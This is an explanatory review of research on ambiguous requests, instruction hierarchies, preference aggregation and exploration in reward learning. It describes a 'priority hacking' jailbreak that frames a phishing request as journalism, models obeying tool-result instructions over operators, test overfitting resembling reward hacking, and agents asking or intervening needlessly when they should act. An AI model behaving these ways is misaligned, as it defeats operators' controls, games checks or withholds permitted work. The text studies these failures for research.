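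Tail objectives for language models often address risks other than uncertainty about what the user wants. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises the average reward over the worst share of the responses a model samples. This makes occasional bad answers less likely, but it takes the reward function as given. If the reward model wrongly favours deletion, a policy that always deletes scores well even on its worst responses. Like worst-case scoring with an ensemble, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) accounts for possible errors in the reward model, but not for what the user left unsaid.

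### Acting, asking or changing the request

The agent doesn't always have to combine the rewards. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, propose a rule based on the actions that would be acceptable under each reading. If Γ(*R*) is the set of acceptable actions when *R* is the true reward, the agent looks for an action in

$$\bigcap_i \Gamma(R_i)$$

If an action is acceptable under every reading of the request, the agent takes it. If each reading has an acceptable action but no action is acceptable under all of them, the agent asks a question to find out which reading the user meant. If the request's constraints make it impossible, the agent proposes the smallest permitted change to them and an action that would then work.

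Suppose a flight is acceptable if its reward is at least 4. A and B are acceptable under the price reading, and B and C under the rest reading. Since B is acceptable under both, the agent books it without asking. If the threshold were 6, only A would be acceptable under the price reading and only C under the rest reading, so the agent would ask which matters more. If the traveller instead insists on at least 6 for both price and rest, no flight qualifies, and asking about the weights would not help. The agent could propose lowering both limits to 5 and booking B.

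The rule needs no probabilities, and it never adds rewards from different readings. But its choices depend heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 4, the agent accepts a reward of 5 from B, though a quick question would have raised the expected reward to 8.2. The benchmark's standard is often stricter, counting only the best actions as acceptable, and by that standard the agent should ask about the flights. The rule also doesn't cover cases where only some readings have an acceptable action. With a threshold of 8, for example, A is acceptable under the price reading, but no action is acceptable under the rest reading.

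Li and colleagues tested models on choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups of participants. They used three pairs of tasks for each kind of problem. In each pair, the same kind of information is missing or restrictive, but the agent should act in only one of the two tasks.

In one set, four people are choosing among four apartments. In the preference pair, the agent should minimise the worst rank that anyone gives the chosen apartment. It can choose apartment 1 without knowing how one resident compares apartments 1 and 3, but it should ask if the missing comparison is between apartments 1 and 2, because the best choice then depends on the answer. In the pair about the group's objective, two possible rules for combining the rankings both select apartment 4. If a third possible rule selects apartment 1, the agent needs to ask, because nobody told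 it to go with the result that most rules give. In the constraint pair, only apartment 3 meets a rent limit of 10,000 and a commute limit of 18 minutes. When the rent limit drops to 7,000, no apartment meets both, and the agent should propose raising one of them.

An exact solver determined the right decision for each of 4,320 tasks. The table shows how often models made the right decision on a single task, on both tasks in a pair, and on all six in a set.

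| Model | Single task | Both in a pair | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 35.1% |

Most mistakes were unnecessary interventions. Of GPT-6 Astra's 321 wrong decisions, 303 came in tasks where it should have acted, as did 468 of Claude's 551. In the earlier benchmarks, by contrast, agents rarely asked. The difference may arise because these prompts listed asking and changing the constraints as options, and the puzzles stated exactly what was unknown. Uncertainty about the group's objective was the hardest kind for Claude and GPT-OSS-120B, which got both tasks right in only 56% and 44% of those pairs, respectively.

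How the prompt described the required answer also affected the decisions. On half of the tasks, the researchers compared the original prompts with prompts that spelled out every field of the answer. GPT-6 Astra's success on pairs rose from 86% to 89%, Claude's from 74% to 82% and Gemini's from 84% to 92%. Asking for evidence as well, such as the best action under each possible preference, raised these figures to 95%, 89% and 94%. Having an agent write down the best action for each reading before it decides therefore seems to be an easy way to improve its decisions.

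A stricter score also checked the content of each action, question or proposed change. GPT-6 Astra passed 51% of the tasks with the original prompts and 94% with the explicit ones. Much of the low score resulted from a flaw in the test, since the original prompts did not consistently specify where to put the answer.

### Which instruction wins

When a company and a traveller give conflicting orders, the usual approach is a hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text returned by tools. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tests which instructions models follow. A system prompt differs from other instructions in its position, role in the chat format and text label, so an ordinary test can't show which of these matters. The paper's benchmark, WhoWins, keeps the wording of the instructions fixed and varies how they reach the model.

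It has 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions from an operator, a configuration file, a user, a tool result and a saved memory note. In one, each source specifies a different style for naming fields, such as camelCase or snake_case. Qwen3-8B used the style from the tool result, the least trusted source in a standard hierarchy. Code scored almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, with reasoning both on and off where possible.

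The table gives ranges across the models in each family, counting only replies that followed one of the instructions.

| Winner | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction, sent first, against a later one | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Later of two instructions from the user, a tool or memory | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| First of two instructions in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
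| First of two instructions in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |

The order of the instructions often mattered more than the authority of whoever gave them, and the effect of order could reverse when the same two instructions were split across two messages instead of placed in one. Even gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained to follow a hierarchy, was less reliable than it appears from its row in the table. When replies that took no action are also counted, gpt-oss-120b followed the operator's instruction 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%.

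In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's policy won 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the real system message than when the same labelled text was at the start of a user message. This held in every model and mode. It may be partly because the chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system message. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no task tools.

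Laddha and colleagues also gave each instruction a priority number and told the models to favor lower numbers. Qwen3.5-122B followed this rule in 76% of decided replies without reasoning and 95% with it. But no model reliably kept even two priority levels in order in 95% of its usable replies. The models rarely mentioned that they had dropped an instruction, and the researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9% of replies flagged a conflict or hedged.

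Most of the instructions were a single line of artificial text, and the study did not include the leading hosted models, so these percentages may not apply to commercial agents. Even so, a developer who puts a spending limit in the system prompt can't assume that the agent will follow it over a later request that conflicts with it.

### Whether a fixed ranking can exist

*Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's priorities as a graph. Each instruction or value is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the model favours the first when the two conflict in a given context. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics form a simple chain, with human safety first, obedience second and self-protection third.

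A set of priorities fits a single ranking only if it contains no cycles, and cycles can arise even when each person's own priorities are consistent. Suppose one colleague ranks three flights A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so any single ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities.

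Priorities also change with context. A novelist may want creativity to outrank factual accuracy, while a researcher wants accuracy first. No single order of the two values suits both users, though a rule that considers the user's purpose could. Tang and colleagues therefore argue that a unified, stable ranking is very hard to achieve, and that some moral dilemmas have no accepted answer. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure a model's priority graph or show how common cycles are. In WhoWins, changing only the order or placement of two instructions often changed which one won, which is some evidence that priorities shift with context.

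Developers can still impose a strict ranking, which is predictable and needs no common scale because the agent never adds rewards from different levels. An agent that puts price first books A, whatever the multiplier on rest. If a ban on deleting backups comes first, no amount of convenience can outweigh it.

The drawback is that a tiny difference in the top priority overrides everything below it. An agent that puts price first would prefer A to a flight scoring 9.9 for price and 10 for rest. Uncertainty makes this worse. If safety comes first and every action carries a slightly different risk, exact ties almost never occur, so the user's wishes almost never affect the choice. A common fix is to set a minimum for the top priority and then optimise the next one. Requiring a price score of at least 5 and then maximising rest selects B.

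Attackers can also exploit a ranking that depends on context, which Tang and colleagues call priority hacking. In their example, a user claiming to be a journalist asks for a phishing email to expose a company that is secretly dumping toxic waste. The request presents phishing as a way to serve justice, which the model may rank above its safety rules. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agent check news archives and legal databases and refuse if it finds no trace of the scandal. That would catch some invented stories, but a real investigation into a secret would leave no public trace either. A firm rule against writing phishing emails would apply whether or not the story was true.

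### Disagreement hidden in preference data

Training one reward model on many people's judgements combines their preferences, even if the developers never chose a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the judgements but is missing from the model's input, such as who the judge is or which instructions they were following.

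In one hypothetical example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from users who are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose that mentioning the grants costs 80% of users 1 point of utility and gains the other 20% 20 points. Mentioning them is then worth 3.2 points on average, but users prefer the response without them in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model learns to score that response higher.

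Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another response:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear. Suppose 60% of travellers have the price reading's weights, 40% have the rest reading's, and all of them always pick the flight they prefer. Flight A then has the highest Borda count, at 0.57, against 0.50 for B and 0.43 for C. Multiplying the rewards of the 40% by ten would make C the best flight on average without changing any comparison. Comparison data therefore cannot reveal the average reward in general, however much is collected. The Borda ranking matches the averages in some cases, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

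Borda counts also reward dishonesty. If the 40% who want C claim to like B best, B's count rises to 0.63 and B beats A. They then get a flight worth 5 to them instead of 3.

Distributional preference learning trains the reward model to give each response a range of scores that reflects this disagreement. Like the reward model of Sun and colleagues, one version predicts a mean μ and standard deviation σ for each response. It estimates the probability that people prefer *a* to *b* as

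$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread is not meant to represent a shortage of data, so it should remain even with unlimited comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons favored the more helpful response and the other half favored the more harmless one. They did not label which comparisons were which. The method detected the conflict: a measure of how much of the variation in scores the response itself explains fell from 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate halves to 0.53 on the mixture. They then checked how often reward models preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules.

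| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, using a very low score from the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since scoring responses by its mean did worse than a standard reward model. The improvement came from scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which gave low scores to answers that one group of judges would hate. These results cover only the reward models' choices, because the researchers did not train a chatbot with the models.

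Caution of this kind would not necessarily help the low-income students. If omitting the grants is worth 0 to everyone, mentioning them has a worst case of −1, and a cautious chatbot leaves them out. If every score for low-income students is instead 20 points lower, omitting the grants has a worst case of −20, and the chatbot mentions them. Both versions describe the same preferences, and comparisons can't show which is right. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the alternative of learning separate reward functions for individuals or groups. Like ROSA's varied responses, this helps only when people can receive different answers. If colleagues have to share a flight, or a company can release only one policy, somebody still has to decide how much each person's preferences count.

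Developers also need to know why annotators' choices differ. If 75% of annotators choose deletion for "clear out the old reports", the annotators may form two groups with firm and opposite views. Every annotator may instead be unsure and pick deletion three times out of four, or half of them may have no preference but be forced by the interface to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that developers cannot distinguish these situations using anonymous forced choices, however many they collect.

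Asking some annotators the same question twice would distinguish firm views from indecision. When answers split 75:25, two different annotators disagree 37.5% of the time. Annotators with firm views would never contradict their own earlier answers, while annotators who were all equally unsure would do so 37.5% of the time. In general, the rate of disagreement between annotators minus the rate of self-contradiction is half of what Saravanan and colleagues call persistent disagreement, the variance between annotators' underlying preferences. Adding a "no preference" button would show how many choices the interface had forced.

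Developers can average out indecision, but firm differences are a reason to personalise, and a lack of preference may mean that the comparison needs another question. In simulations, only the combination of repeated questions and a "no preference" option reliably identified which of these responses was right. Saravanan and colleagues did not test this with real annotators, who might remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent.

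## Exploring to learn the reward from fewer judgements

Many human judgements improve a reward model very little because the model could already predict which of two responses the judge would pick. Exploration means asking for judgements where the reward is still unknown. An agent can also explore by trying an action to find out how good it is.

### Randomness and exploration

Suppose an agent can give a familiar response whose reward is known to be 5, or a new one whose reward has a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. The two are equally good on average. But if the agent learned the true reward of the new response, it could use whichever was better from then on and get an average reward of 6.6, so learning adds an average of up to 1.6 to the reward of each later use.

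With η = 4, the cautious effective reward of the new response is 3, so a cautious agent never tries it. The agent therefore gets no evidence about the response, and the value stays at 3. An optimistic agent values the new response at 7 and tries it at once.

Another approach is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws one reward function from its posterior and acts as if it were true. Half the draws put the new response above 5, so the agent tries it half the time. The table shows how often it does so as evidence accumulates, if each trial measures the true reward with a random error whose standard deviation is also 4. The last column is for an agent that maximises average reward plus an entropy bonus with α = 2.

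| Evidence about the new response | Mean and standard deviation | Optimistic value | Thompson sampling tries it | Entropy bonus tries it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0, 4.0 | 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| One reading of 1 | 3.0, 2.8 | 4.0 | 24% | 27% |
| Four readings averaging 1 | 1.8, 1.8 | 2.2 | 4% | 17% |
| Four readings averaging 9 | 8.2, 1.8 | 8.6 | 96% | 83% |
| Certainty that it is worth 1 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 | 0% | 12% |

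The entropy bonus and Thompson sampling both split the choices evenly at first, but for different reasons. The entropy bonus does so because the means are equal, and it would do the same for two responses that were both certainly worth 5, where there is nothing to learn. It also keeps choosing the new response 12% of the time after the agent knows that it is bad, whereas Thompson sampling stops when the uncertainty is gone. The optimistic agent stops sooner, since a single unlucky reading of 1 can end its exploration by lowering the new response's value to 4.

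### Early experiments on choosing comparisons

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested this difference on preference comparisons. A small Gemini model wrote candidate responses to each prompt, and the agent chose two to show to a simulated judge, which was a reward model built on a much larger Gemini model. They compared four ways of choosing:

- Passive exploration takes two random responses from the language model.
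- Boltzmann exploration takes two of 100 candidates, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(*r*/τ), where *r* is the predicted reward.
- Infomax uses an ensemble of ten reward models and takes the pair whose predicted result varies most between them.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward model from the ensemble and takes the response it scores highest, then keeps drawing until another model gives a different response.

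Boltzmann exploration behaves much like the best policy under a KL penalty with β = τ, because its candidates come from the language model. It was the best method without uncertainty estimates, but it performed far worse than double Thompson sampling. Passive exploration needed 30,000 comparisons to reach a level of performance that double Thompson sampling reached with about 3,000.

One prompt shows why. The simulated judge preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time, but both methods at some point predicted that it would prefer the second. The ensemble's range of predictions still included the right answer, and double Thompson sampling later corrected the error. Boltzmann exploration was still making it after 40,000 comparisons.

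Infomax did very well early on and then fell behind. It will use a judgement to compare two responses known to be poor if their ranking is uncertain.

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes live users, for whom every response matters, from paid annotators, who aren't harmed by a bad one. For live users, the method picks both responses to be compared by Thompson sampling. For annotators, it picks the first that way, then picks the response whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain result.

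They tested language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on summarisation, again with a simulated judge. The annotator version needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as passive training to reach a given win rate. They also compared it with the live-user version and with a rule that considered only uncertainty. During training, the live-user version gave the best responses and the uncertainty rule gave the worst. The annotator version produced the best final model, followed by the uncertainty rule and then the live-user version.

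### Choosing comparisons for a larger model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied these ideas at Google DeepMind to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input *z* that selects one of 100 ensemble members. Each member adds a fixed random network to a trained one, which helps keep the members' predictions apart where there is little data. All members share the main network, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

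Training repeats these steps for batches of 64 prompts:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. For each pair, every ensemble member predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the first response.
3. The system sends the judge the pair whose predictions vary most:

$$(y, y') = \arg\max_{y,y'} \mathrm{Var}_z\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\big]$$

4. The judge's choices update the reward model and the ensemble, and the reward model then updates the policy.

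The rule therefore targets epistemic uncertainty. When four members all predict 0.5, the variance of their predictions is zero, but when they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, it is 0.16.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." An entropy bonus over words can't make this distinction, as the example of "Deleting" and "Removing" showed. However, the ensemble in the sentiment example had not yet been trained, so the result reflects differences in the network's features more than anything the members had learned about the judge.

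The system needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. In offline training, the starting model writes all the responses before the developers train the reward model and policy. The new system also updated both models after every batch, which improved results even without uncertainty estimates, so its choice of pairs explains only part of the reduction. The researchers had to add a small positive number to every training signal to keep the continuous training from collapsing.

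The judge was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Its judgements also determined the win rates, so the test measures how quickly the system learned this judge's preferences. Human choices may be less consistent or harder to predict.

The paper's other headline figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of choices needed, is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to the win rates and extended them to the point where their system, with one million choices, matched offline training with one billion. One billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the experiment. They also used a formula in which every method's win rate approaches 100% with enough data, but in the 2024 experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, which used smaller models, every method's win rate appeared to level off.

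The new system's selection rule is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. One likely reason it works better here is that the language model writing the candidates now improves during training, whereas in 2024 it stayed fixed. Most of the 16 candidates are then fairly good, so the rule has fewer chances to select poor ones for judgement.

### POETS: an ensemble of policies

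Thompson sampling normally needs a posterior over reward functions and a way to find the best response for each reward function drawn from it. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) combines the two by training several policies. It starts from KL-regularised Thompson sampling, which draws a reward function from the posterior and then follows the policy that is best for that function under a KL penalty.

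In the example with two responses, suppose the reference policy gives each the same probability and β = 1. The agent chooses the new response 98% of the time if it draws a reward of 9 for it, and 2% of the time if it draws 1. Most of the randomness therefore comes from the draw. The KL penalty adds the 2% chance of choosing the response with the lower reward, which would remain even if the agent were certain of the rewards.

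A policy trained with a KL penalty encodes a reward function up to a constant, so an ensemble of such policies is also an ensemble of reward functions. POETS therefore doesn't train a separate reward model. It carries out approximate Thompson sampling by picking one policy from the ensemble at random and sampling a response from it.

Each policy learns by making its encoded reward *r*_π match the observed reward *r*. The training loss for a response compares both with their averages over a group of responses, written with bars:

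$$L(y) = \big[(r(y) - \bar r) - (r_\pi(y) - \bar r_\pi)\big]^2$$

Subtracting the averages removes the unknown constant. The gradient of this loss, averaged over the group, is the same as GRPO's apart from scaling, so ordinary GRPO amounts to POETS with a single policy and no estimate of uncertainty.

The policies have to differ where there is little evidence. POETS does this by bootstrapping, which trains each policy on its own random version of the data. Each response gets a separate weight for each policy, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Each policy's training therefore skips about 37% of the responses, counts another 37% once, and counts the rest two or more times. All the policies reach a conclusion that many responses support, but they can differ on one that only one or two responses support, because some policies are trained without those responses.

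The policies in POETS share nearly all their weights and differ only in small adapters on the last layer. For a model with 8 billion parameters, using 16 policies instead of one increased total running time by 7.7% and peak memory by 16.8%, whereas 16 separate models would take about 16 times the computation and memory. The training step took 26% longer, but most of the running time is spent generating responses, and each response comes from only one policy. Eight policies worked about as well and took 3.6% more running time than one. The adapters' learning rate needs tuning, because the policies stay too similar if it is too low.

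### What the regret bound covers

Regret is the reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it is still learning. Let *J* be the true expected reward minus the KL penalty, and π\* the policy that maximises it. Menet and colleagues prove that over *T* rounds, KL-regularised Thompson sampling satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big] = O\big(\sqrt{T\,\gamma_T}\big)$$

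where γ_T is the most information that *T* observations could give about the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, γ_T grows only as *d* ln *T*. Ignoring the logarithm, 100 times as much data then cuts the average loss per round to a tenth.

The proof relies on the true reward function and the one the agent draws having the same distribution, given the evidence so far. The best policy under the true reward therefore scores as well on average as the agent's policy under the reward it drew. This makes the regret the difference between the agent's policy's scores under the drawn reward and the true one. The policy is the same in both, so the KL penalties cancel, leaving only the error in the estimated reward, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

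The theorem assumes that the true reward comes from a known Gaussian prior, that observations have Gaussian noise, and that the agent draws from the exact posterior. POETS only approximates those draws, and the researchers say the bound is not a formal guarantee for POETS. A Gaussian prior would also be a poor fit for an instruction with two distinct readings.

One test did suggest that the approximation contains useful information. On three molecule-design tasks, the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error was 0.47 to 0.50. A perfect Gaussian model could reach at most 0.58, because individual errors are random even when their variance is known. But the correlation doesn't show whether the variances are the right size, since it would be the same if every variance were ten times too small.

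### Results on search, mathematics and code

Most of the POETS experiments are scientific searches, in which a program scores each candidate. The table gives the best score found after a certain number of candidates, averaged over 25 runs. EvoSearch prompts a language model to combine and alter earlier candidates, while the evolution strategy makes random changes without a language model. For these results, POETS reused its four most recent batches of data.

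| Method | Protein stability, 500 candidates | Protein stability, 4,000 | Quantum circuit, 1,000 | Quantum circuit, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | – | 10.11 | 10.31 |
| EvoSearch with Qwen3-8B | −3.9 | 26.9 | 11.00 | 11.37 |
| Evolution strategy | 7.6 | 72.3 | 10.65 | 12.93 |
| POETS | 70.4 | 92.1 | 10.77 | 11.52 |

POETS was far ahead at the start of the protein search, partly because it used a language model trained on proteins. EvoSearch, which used a much larger general model, had overtaken it by the 4,000th candidate, with a score of 95.8. On quantum circuits, POETS clearly beat GRPO, but the evolution strategy beat both by the end. That strategy relies on hand-written rules for changing a circuit, which POETS does not need.

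Menet and colleagues also tested on the circuit task whether tuning the entropy bonus or the KL penalty could replace the ensemble. They varied α and β for both POETS and GRPO, and neither change made GRPO search broadly and then converge as POETS did. POETS also used an entropy bonus on this task, because the starting model's circuits varied very little and an ensemble can't direct exploration until its policies produce different outputs to learn from.

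On competition mathematics, GRPO overfitted when it reused old responses or saw the same questions many times, and POETS largely avoided this. On programming problems, the models trained on an average of 2.65 public tests per problem, and the researchers then checked the programs on about 37 private ones. GRPO improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones, which resembles reward hacking, while the gains from POETS carried over to the private tests. However, the researchers had given GRPO a fast-learning adapter to match the design of POETS, and this contributed to its overfitting.

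A bin-packing task gave a similar but weaker result. The best POETS program wasted slightly more bins than GRPO's on problems of the size used in training (0.83% against 0.76%), but fewer on problems twice as large (0.44% against 0.56%).

### A bonus for unfamiliar comparisons

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses optimism instead of random draws. Its method, DEPO, represents each pair of responses by the difference ψ between their features. The pair's bonus is a constant times the standard deviation that a Bayesian last layer would assign to ψ. DEPO adds this bonus, whereas a cautious developer subtracts a penalty based on the same standard deviation. In the earlier example with length and politeness, a one-unit difference in politeness would earn ten times the bonus of a one-unit difference in length.

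In the version the researchers trained, the bonus is inside a logistic function, which limits its effect. A larger bonus can strengthen the push towards a response that training has made less likely than under the reference policy, but it slightly weakens the push towards other responses.

The paper gives two regret bounds, both of which assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features. The part due to exploration grows as *d*√*T* in the worst case, and as √(*dT*/*m*) if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space with an average squared size of at least *m*. The second bound can improve on the first only in constants and logarithmic factors, although the researchers present it as potentially tighter. They assume that ψ has length at most 1, so *m* is at most 1/*d* and the second bound is at least *d*√*T*.

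The gains were modest. After three rounds of training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model on held-out prompts, compared with 72.5% for ordinary direct preference optimisation and 73.2% for the best earlier exploration method. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, DEPO scored 41.6, ordinary direct preference optimisation 36.1 and the best earlier exploration method 40.1. Doubling the exploration weight reduced DEPO's win rate on the held-out prompts to 72.4%, just below ordinary direct preference optimisation.

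### Thompson sampling in words

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, used language models to carry out Thompson sampling without training them. The posterior is a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. One model reads the summary and writes a single plausible hypothesis, a second acts as if that hypothesis were true, and a third revises the summary after the attempt.

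In Wordle, for example, the first model might guess that the hidden word is "crane", and the second then plays "crane". With GPT-4o, this method explored better than three other agent designs using the same model. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1 in the best of those designs did not significantly improve on it.

The customer-service test is the one most like an unclear request. A customer describes a technical problem, and in each of 20 turns the agent asks a question or suggests a solution. When GPT-4o wrote the initial list of possible causes, it sometimes left out the real one, and the agent could not recover. When the researchers made sure the list included the real cause, the agent did far better than the other designs. Like inferring a reward from language, the method depends on having the right hypothesis from the start.

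A language model is also a poor source of random draws. In a game with five slot machines, one of which paid out most often, GPT-4o usually sampled a hypothesis in which the machine with the most wins so far was the best. Arumugam and Griffiths had to raise the sampling temperature above 1 to get choices that resembled Thompson sampling. In another test, with random movement between three locations, GPT-4o failed and o1-mini matched the classical algorithm, but planning problems returned in a larger version. These models are old, so current ones may handle larger problems.

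### When to be optimistic and when to be cautious

Without a recycle bin, Thompson sampling would do much worse than always archiving the folder of old reports, with an expected reward of −11.6 compared with 6.25. The agent would draw the "delete" reading 75% of the time and permanently delete the files before learning what the user wanted.

The agent could instead describe both plans and let the user choose before it does anything. A poor proposal then takes some of the user's attention, but no files are lost. Optimism suits preference comparisons for the same reason, since an annotator can reject a plan to delete a database without anyone running it.

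Optimism about the reward is useful only if a judgement follows. If a developer trains a policy on optimistic rewards that nobody checks, the policy will learn to produce the responses that the reward model overrates. A developer could sensibly choose comparisons optimistically and then train the final policy on a cautious estimate of the reward, but none of these experiments tested that combination. Asghari and colleagues, for instance, use their ensemble only to choose questions and train the policy on a single estimate of the reward.

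The more often an agent will use an experiment's result, the more risk the experiment justifies. In the first example, knowing the true reward was worth 1.6 per later use, so a trial that revealed it at a loss of 16 would make up that loss after ten uses. If a user makes a request only once, the agent may never use the result again. If the same user often asks the agent to clear folders, one answer could improve many later decisions, provided that the agent remembers it and the user's wishes stay the same.

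Saving human judgements also takes computation. The Gemma system writes 16 responses for every two that the judge sees, and the 2024 experiments generated 100. The extra computation is usually worthwhile when people are the judges, but less so when a program can score responses almost for free. With live users, exploration also gives some people worse answers so that later answers can be better.

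### The gap between these tests and ambiguous requests

Apart from the experiments by Arumugam and Griffiths, all of these results concern single responses. Asghari and colleagues leave longer conversations and agents to future work. POETS can't yet handle tasks with a reward at each step, because the constant that cancels in its training loss then depends on the agent's state. Its rewards also came from programs that scored proteins, circuits, answers or code, so its experiments don't show how it would learn from a user whose instructions left something out.

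Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement could lead the system to collect fewer judgements on ambiguous requests. Once the ensemble members agree that 75% of annotators read "clear out the old reports" as deletion, the system will stop asking annotators about it. Another anonymous vote would add almost nothing to the reward model's training, but the agent will still have to ask the next user which meaning they intend.
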